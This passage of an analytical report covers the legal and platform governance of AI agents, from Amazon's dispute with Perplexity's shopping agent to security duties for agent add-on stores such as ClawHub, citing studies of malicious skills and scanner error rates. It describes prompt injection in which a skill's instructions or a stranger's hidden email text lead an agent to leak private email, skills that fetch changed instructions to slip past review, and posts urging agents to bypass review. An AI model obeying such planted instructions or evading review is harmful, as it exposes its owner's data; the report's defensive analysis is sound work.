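The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. Those terms bind customers, so Amazon can close the account of someone who uses a forbidden agent. Suing the customer would make less sense, because Amazon would be suing someone who buys from it and would have to show what it lost when they used an agent to buy something at full price.

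Enforcing the terms against the developer is harder, because a developer that never accepted them can't break them. The platform can either show that the developer did accept them, perhaps by opening an account to test its product, or claim tortious interference, meaning that the developer knowingly caused customers to break their own agreements with the platform.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, shows what a contract claim can achieve. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying pages open to everyone was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended after more than five years with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

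Goldman recalls a 2007 case that is closer to Comet. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that bought scarce tickets from Ticketmaster, and it routed their requests through many IP addresses to make them harder to block. Although the brokers ran the software, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether Amazon might likewise beat Perplexity on other grounds. RMG helped its customers get around a block, and a court could see Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant as similar.

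Contract gives platforms a great deal of power if courts enforce every term. Goldman worries that people would then have to check whether they were allowed to visit each site before going there. He also sees why the law might back a company that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon has. A court could address both concerns by enforcing a ban against a developer that was warned directly, but being slower to penalise a customer who never read the terms.

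### Trespass to chattels

American law also protects movable property from interference through the doctrine of trespass to chattels, which courts have applied to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a website that compared auctions was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, up to roughly 1.5% of the requests eBay received. eBay couldn't show that its site had slowed down, but a federal court in California still granted an injunction, partly because other companies might do the same if it refused, and together they could overload the servers.

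Shopping agents could reach that level quickly. Suppose an agent makes 20 times as many requests as a person shopping by hand, as some platforms have suggested. If a share *x* of customers use agents, the agents' share of all requests is

20*x* / (1 + 19*x*),

which reaches 1.5% when about one customer in 1,300 has an agent.

The California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel complained that its staff lost time reading and discussing them. The court held that this was not trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. It interpreted *Bidder's Edge* as a case about a threat to the servers themselves.

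A marketplace therefore needs evidence that agents are slowing its systems or soon will, and a judge may ask why a rate limit wouldn't solve the problem. Trespass helps a social network even less if its complaint is about what agents write. The account that joins strangers' conversations about personal finance wastes its readers' time, as Hamidi's emails did, but doesn't strain the servers. The platform would also have to show that the developer, and not thousands of separate customers, had sent the requests, which is the same question raised in the Perplexity appeal.

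### Competition law

Under *Trinko*, American law generally doesn't require a company to help its competitors. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of a resort's four mountains stopped selling a joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth, although the arrangement had been profitable. That exception is of little help to Perplexity, because Amazon never welcomed it. A partner would have a better case if a platform had admitted its agent for years and then expelled it in favour of the platform's own agent.

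European authorities have been more willing to intervene. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for companies that use WhatsApp to message people, excluding other firms' general-purpose AI chatbots. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures.

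The Italian order was an interim one, meant to keep competitors in business until the authority reached a decision, so it was not a finding that Meta had broken the law. The excluded chatbots also differed from shopping agents, because people wrote to them on WhatsApp as they would to a business, and the chatbots didn't act in anyone's account. But the argument also applies to a dominant marketplace that has its own shopping agent and shuts out everyone else's. It would need a good reason to do so, and a risk of fraud might not be enough if a milder rule could control it. The argument doesn't apply to platforms without a dominant position, such as a small forum.

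### What a platform may do today

An American platform can block an agent by technical means without a court's permission. When the Ninth Circuit refused to bar Perplexity from Amazon's store, it did not require Amazon to admit Perplexity's Comet. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, and Modern Retail (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had added a rule against the program that fetches live pages for ChatGPT's users. In practice, a platform can block only the agents it can detect. Amazon tried and failed to block Comet before it sued, and a stricter filter would also have blocked some people.

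A platform may also ban agents in its terms, or admit only those that identify themselves. In Europe it must normally give reasons when it suspends an account for breaking either rule. Requiring identification is easier to defend than a complete ban, because a developer that ignores the requirement can't claim it had no acceptable means of access. No general American law yet requires an agent to identify itself to the sites it visits, so if a developer refuses, the platform has to rely on its contract or its filters.

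If a platform sues, its chances depend on how the agent connects to it. A developer still faces a serious threat under hacking law if its own servers keep connecting after the platform has told it to stop. If the agent runs in the customer's browser, the platform will probably need a contract or interference claim, or proof that the traffic is harming its servers. Amazon can close a customer's account today, but its contract claims against Perplexity could take years to resolve.

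## What app stores and add-on marketplaces owe

Amazon can try to stop an agent at its own checkout, but a store that distributes add-ons has no comparable control over what they do later. It has to rely on reviewing them before release and recalling them afterwards. Both are difficult for the email add-on described earlier, which lets an OpenClaw agent read and send its owner's messages.

Most add-ons for agents like OpenClaw are skills, which are folders of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts for it to run. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access it already has, so a skill can steal email without containing any harmful code. A sentence telling the agent to send a copy of each attachment to an outside address could be enough.

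### The minimum duties

In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) imagines a small finance team that installs an add-on to reconcile invoices. The add-on asks for broad access to email and files, which looks reasonable. A week later, a supplier calls because a confidential attachment has gone astray. Nobody can tell which add-on ran or what it sent, and the store can't confirm who published the add-on or whether disabling it stops it.

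Bouzoukas, who works on platform governance, thinks a store isn't ready to distribute such add-ons at scale unless its own records show what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped. He proposes six minimum duties:

1. Verify who published each add-on and track its versions.
2. State plainly what it can access and do, and by default give it only the permissions it needs.
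3. Restrict risky actions by default, especially rapid, repeated ones.
4. Give users a readable record of what ran and what changed.
5. Be able to disable an add-on, or one of its permissions, so that it actually stops.
6. Remove abusive add-ons within a stated time and notify the people affected.

Stores would also publish what share of their add-ons have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long they typically take to disable and remove a harmful add-on.

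### Who submitted the add-on

In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account could publish an add-on, called a skill, on OpenClaw's store, ClawHub, by uploading a single file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers also republish the same skill under new names and new authors. A harmful skill that ClawHub removed could therefore be back the next day.

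Tracking publishers could therefore prevent a lot of harm with little effort. OpenClaw now forbids people to switch accounts to evade a ban, but it can enforce this only if it recognises the new account. A digital signature would show that two versions came from the same publisher, but not who that publisher is. The trader checks in the EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't cover a hobbyist who gives away an email add-on. A store could verify publishers' identities only for add-ons that read private messages or handle money, and keep the names confidential. People could still publish a recipe converter anonymously.

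### How many add-ons are malicious

Estimates differ widely, mainly because researchers examined different stores and counted different things.

Bitdefender Labs reported in February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious, a high early figure cited by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), from the security company Koi, describes an audit of all of ClawHub around the start of that month. Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, and 17 posed as tools for Gmail and other Google office products. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in the store, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

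In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to search skills for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 26.1% of them. The patterns included careless code and excessive access as well as malice, so this much-quoted figure isn't the share of skills that are malicious. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test. They screened 98,380 skills, ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolation with fake passwords as bait, and examined by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They probably missed some malicious skills, because they ran each one for at most 60 seconds and didn't run those that passed the screening.

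*MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of seven stores in which researchers confirmed by hand 400 of the 620 skills their tool had flagged. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own automated verdicts. NVIDIA supplies one of the store's scanners.

| Study | Skills examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
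| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Audit; a researcher validated every finding | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two stores | Automated search of text and code | 26.1% with a vulnerability; 5.2% with a severe one |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from two stores | Screening, test runs, manual review | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven stores | Automated scan, manual review | 400 malicious (0.27%) |
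| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | The store's automated verdict | 206 malicious (0.31%); 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |

ClawHub probably did become safer after February, but the table can't show by how much, since Koi and the store used different methods.

The stores responded to most of these reports. The two stores in *Do Not Mention This to the User* removed all 157 skills. In February, ClawHub began sending every upload to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. OpenClaw said it would block malicious skills, put a warning on suspicious ones and re-scan everything daily, but cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet". In June, ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner, and OpenClaw announced that an AI agent would weigh all the scanners' results before publication. But Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. ClawHub deleted them and banned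 the accounts. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three stores that already claimed to check for them.

### How an email add-on fares in review

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best scanner used by any store missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, which is why the store needs the other scanners. Yang and colleagues didn't test the combined verdict of ClawHub's scanners. Two other stores, SkillsMP and skills.rest, run no scanner.

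Email add-ons are particularly hard to judge because an honest one has to use a login and send data over the internet, which makes it look much like a dishonest one. More than a third of the mistaken findings that Yang and colleagues examined involved access to login details or local files. A scanner blocked one phone-call skill for sending its key to the company that had issued it, which is how such services log in.

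The rarity of malicious skills makes this worse, as it does for bot detection. Suppose a store has 65,000 skills and 0.3% are malicious, roughly the share ClawHub's verdicts suggest. A scanner with the error rates above would catch 185 of the 195 malicious skills but wrongly flag about 11,500 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

Checking where a skill came from can clear many false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues compared flagged skills with the software projects that contained them in *Context Matters* (2026), and only 15 of 2,887 skill-project pairs still looked suspicious. However, a careful attacker could imitate a genuine project, and the method puts newcomers at a disadvantage because it also scores a project's age and popularity.

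ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning, which is reasonable when most flags are wrong. But if more than a third of listings carry a warning, people will learn to ignore it. Scanners also miss things that people would question. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two reviewers judge 180 skills from a pool of 276 on ClawHub, without seeing the scanners' results. They estimate that about 24% of the skills in the pool that no scanner had flagged deserved a closer look. The reviewers considered concerns such as privacy as well as malice, and the pool doesn't represent the whole store.

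### What the user learns about permissions

Someone installing an email add-on would want to know whether it can send messages or only read them. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 6,309 skill listings on ClawHub and SkillsMP. They found signs that half of the skills could run commands on the user's computer and that 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Developers can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers included this information. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill could do.

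Even an accurate list of tools wouldn't protect the user, because it doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, listing a tool only lets the agent use it without asking. Pandey and colleagues contrast this with Android apps and browser extensions, whose developers tend to request too many permissions because the system blocks whatever they haven't requested. Skill developers don't have that reason to declare anything.

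Since June, ClawHub has attached a Skill Card to every skill, listing its publisher, origin, capabilities and scan results. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details rather than relying on the publisher's description. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also describes a separate risk level, which shows how much power a skill has when used as intended. These measures largely fulfil Bouzoukas's duty of disclosure, but they don't limit an add-on to the permissions it needs, which he also requires.

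The email provider is better placed to enforce that. If it issues a token that allows reading but not sending, the add-on can't use that token to forward an invoice, whatever its instructions. The token doesn't protect against this if the agent works in a browser where its owner is already signed in, because the agent can then press "send" itself.

### Updates that change behaviour

A publisher could submit a safe email add-on, wait for people to install it, and then release a harmful version. ClawHub scans each new version, so it might catch the harmful one.

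A store is much less likely to catch a change in what an add-on does when the change doesn't require an update. One skill that Unit 42 found gave financial advice from a list that it downloaded from its publisher's website every time it ran. The publisher could change what the agent recommended, and earn commission on it, without touching the copy in the store. Scanning the same files every day wouldn't reveal the change. Older stores had this problem too. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which found that developers could change what an add-on did after Amazon had approved it.

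When a store only links to skills hosted elsewhere, a stranger may also be able to take over an abandoned project and gain control of its listed skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects where this was possible, affecting 121 listed skills. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

A store could require add-ons to include their instructions in the files it reviews and to declare any outside source they load. An email add-on has to load emails, which are outside text, but it doesn't need to fetch new instructions from its publisher.

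### Reports and recall

Users may be slow to notice a harmful add-on. An email add-on that secretly copies messages can seem to work perfectly, and the first complaint may come from someone whose message it leaked. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments, so the store can't expect much warning from its users.

Once ClawHub receives a report, it can hide or revoke the listing and ban the publisher, who can appeal. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells people not to install a hidden or revoked skill, but it sets no deadline for removal and gives no procedure for disabling installed copies or warning the people who have them. OpenClaw also promises public disclosure when a failure by the store lets malicious content reach users. A public notice is useful, but many of the people affected will never see it.

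Recalling a skill is difficult partly because OpenClaw, to protect its users' privacy, sends the foundation only a daily version check by default. The foundation could publish a list of revoked skills, which each copy of OpenClaw would download during that check and compare with its installed skills. The owner would get a warning about any match, and the store still wouldn't know who had installed what. Koi already offers a tool that checks installed skills against its own list.

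The software should probably disable a revoked skill automatically but let the owner turn it back on, since scanners make many mistakes. The warning also has to tell the owner what else to do, because disabling the email add-on doesn't cancel a token its publisher copied or change a stolen password. Unit 42 describes early malware that stayed on the computer after its owner removed the skill.

Bouzoukas's four questions are harder to answer. A store could answer all of them from its own records only if it monitored what every add-on did in every user's inbox. It makes more sense for the store to record each add-on's publisher, versions and removal date, and for the agent software to keep a log of its actions on the owner's device. A malicious skill might alter that log, so the email provider's record of what the agent read and sent would be a useful check. Even a complete log may not show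 which skill caused the agent to forward the attachment if several were loaded at the time.

### Speed, small developers and rivals

Developers reasonably fear that review will delay their work, including urgent security fixes. Automated review can be quick. The AI-based scans that Yang and colleagues ran averaged between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill, and cost at most about 55 cents. Human review would take much longer. The skills on ClawHub in June included 26,229 that dated from March alone. Spending fifteen minutes on each of those would have taken about 6,600 hours, or a month's work for about 40 people.

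A store should have a person review every skill that can read private messages, however few people have installed it. Reviewing only the most popular 1% of skills would cover 21% of ClawHub's downloads, but attackers have inflated download counts, and a thief may need only one victim with a valuable inbox.

Bouzoukas anticipates the complaint that minimum standards protect large companies, and replies that small stores can implement these duties and outsiders can verify them without a proprietary certificate. This reply works better for stores than for developers. A company can assign someone to contest a mistaken flag, but a volunteer may give up. Clear reasons for each flag and a quick appeal would help volunteers more than an exemption from review, which attackers would also use.

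A store's owner could also reject a competitor's add-on and call it a security decision. ClawHub relies on tools from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Tencent, which all have their own AI products to promote. Nobody appears to have tested whether those tools rate rivals' skills more harshly. OpenClaw has published its scan results, so someone could test this, but stores can also withdraw information. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skills became inaccessible and users' comments disappeared from its pages.

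The danger is smaller as long as people can install skills from elsewhere, because a rejected developer can still reach them. But users and their agents can then also bypass review, as some posts on Moltbook urged agents to do.

### Harmless tools in combination

Reviewers can't foresee everything an agent will do with a tool. Suppose one add-on reads email and another uploads files to a shared folder. Neither is malicious, and both pass review. A stranger then sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent uses the second add-on to publish what it found with the first. *SkillProbe* (2026) points out that two of the largest earlier audits explicitly left out such chains of skills. A store can't test every combination, since 65,000 skills make more than two billion pairs.

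This objection is sound, but it is mostly an argument against relying on review. A read-only token would still limit what the email add-on could do, and the agent could ask its owner before sharing anything from the inbox. Bouzoukas's third duty, restricting risky actions by default, would help more here than a better scanner, but it falls largely on whoever makes the agent software. The OpenClaw Foundation is responsible for both the ClawHub store and the software, so it could make that change itself. A store that only lists skills for other companies' agents would have to persuade those companies to make it.
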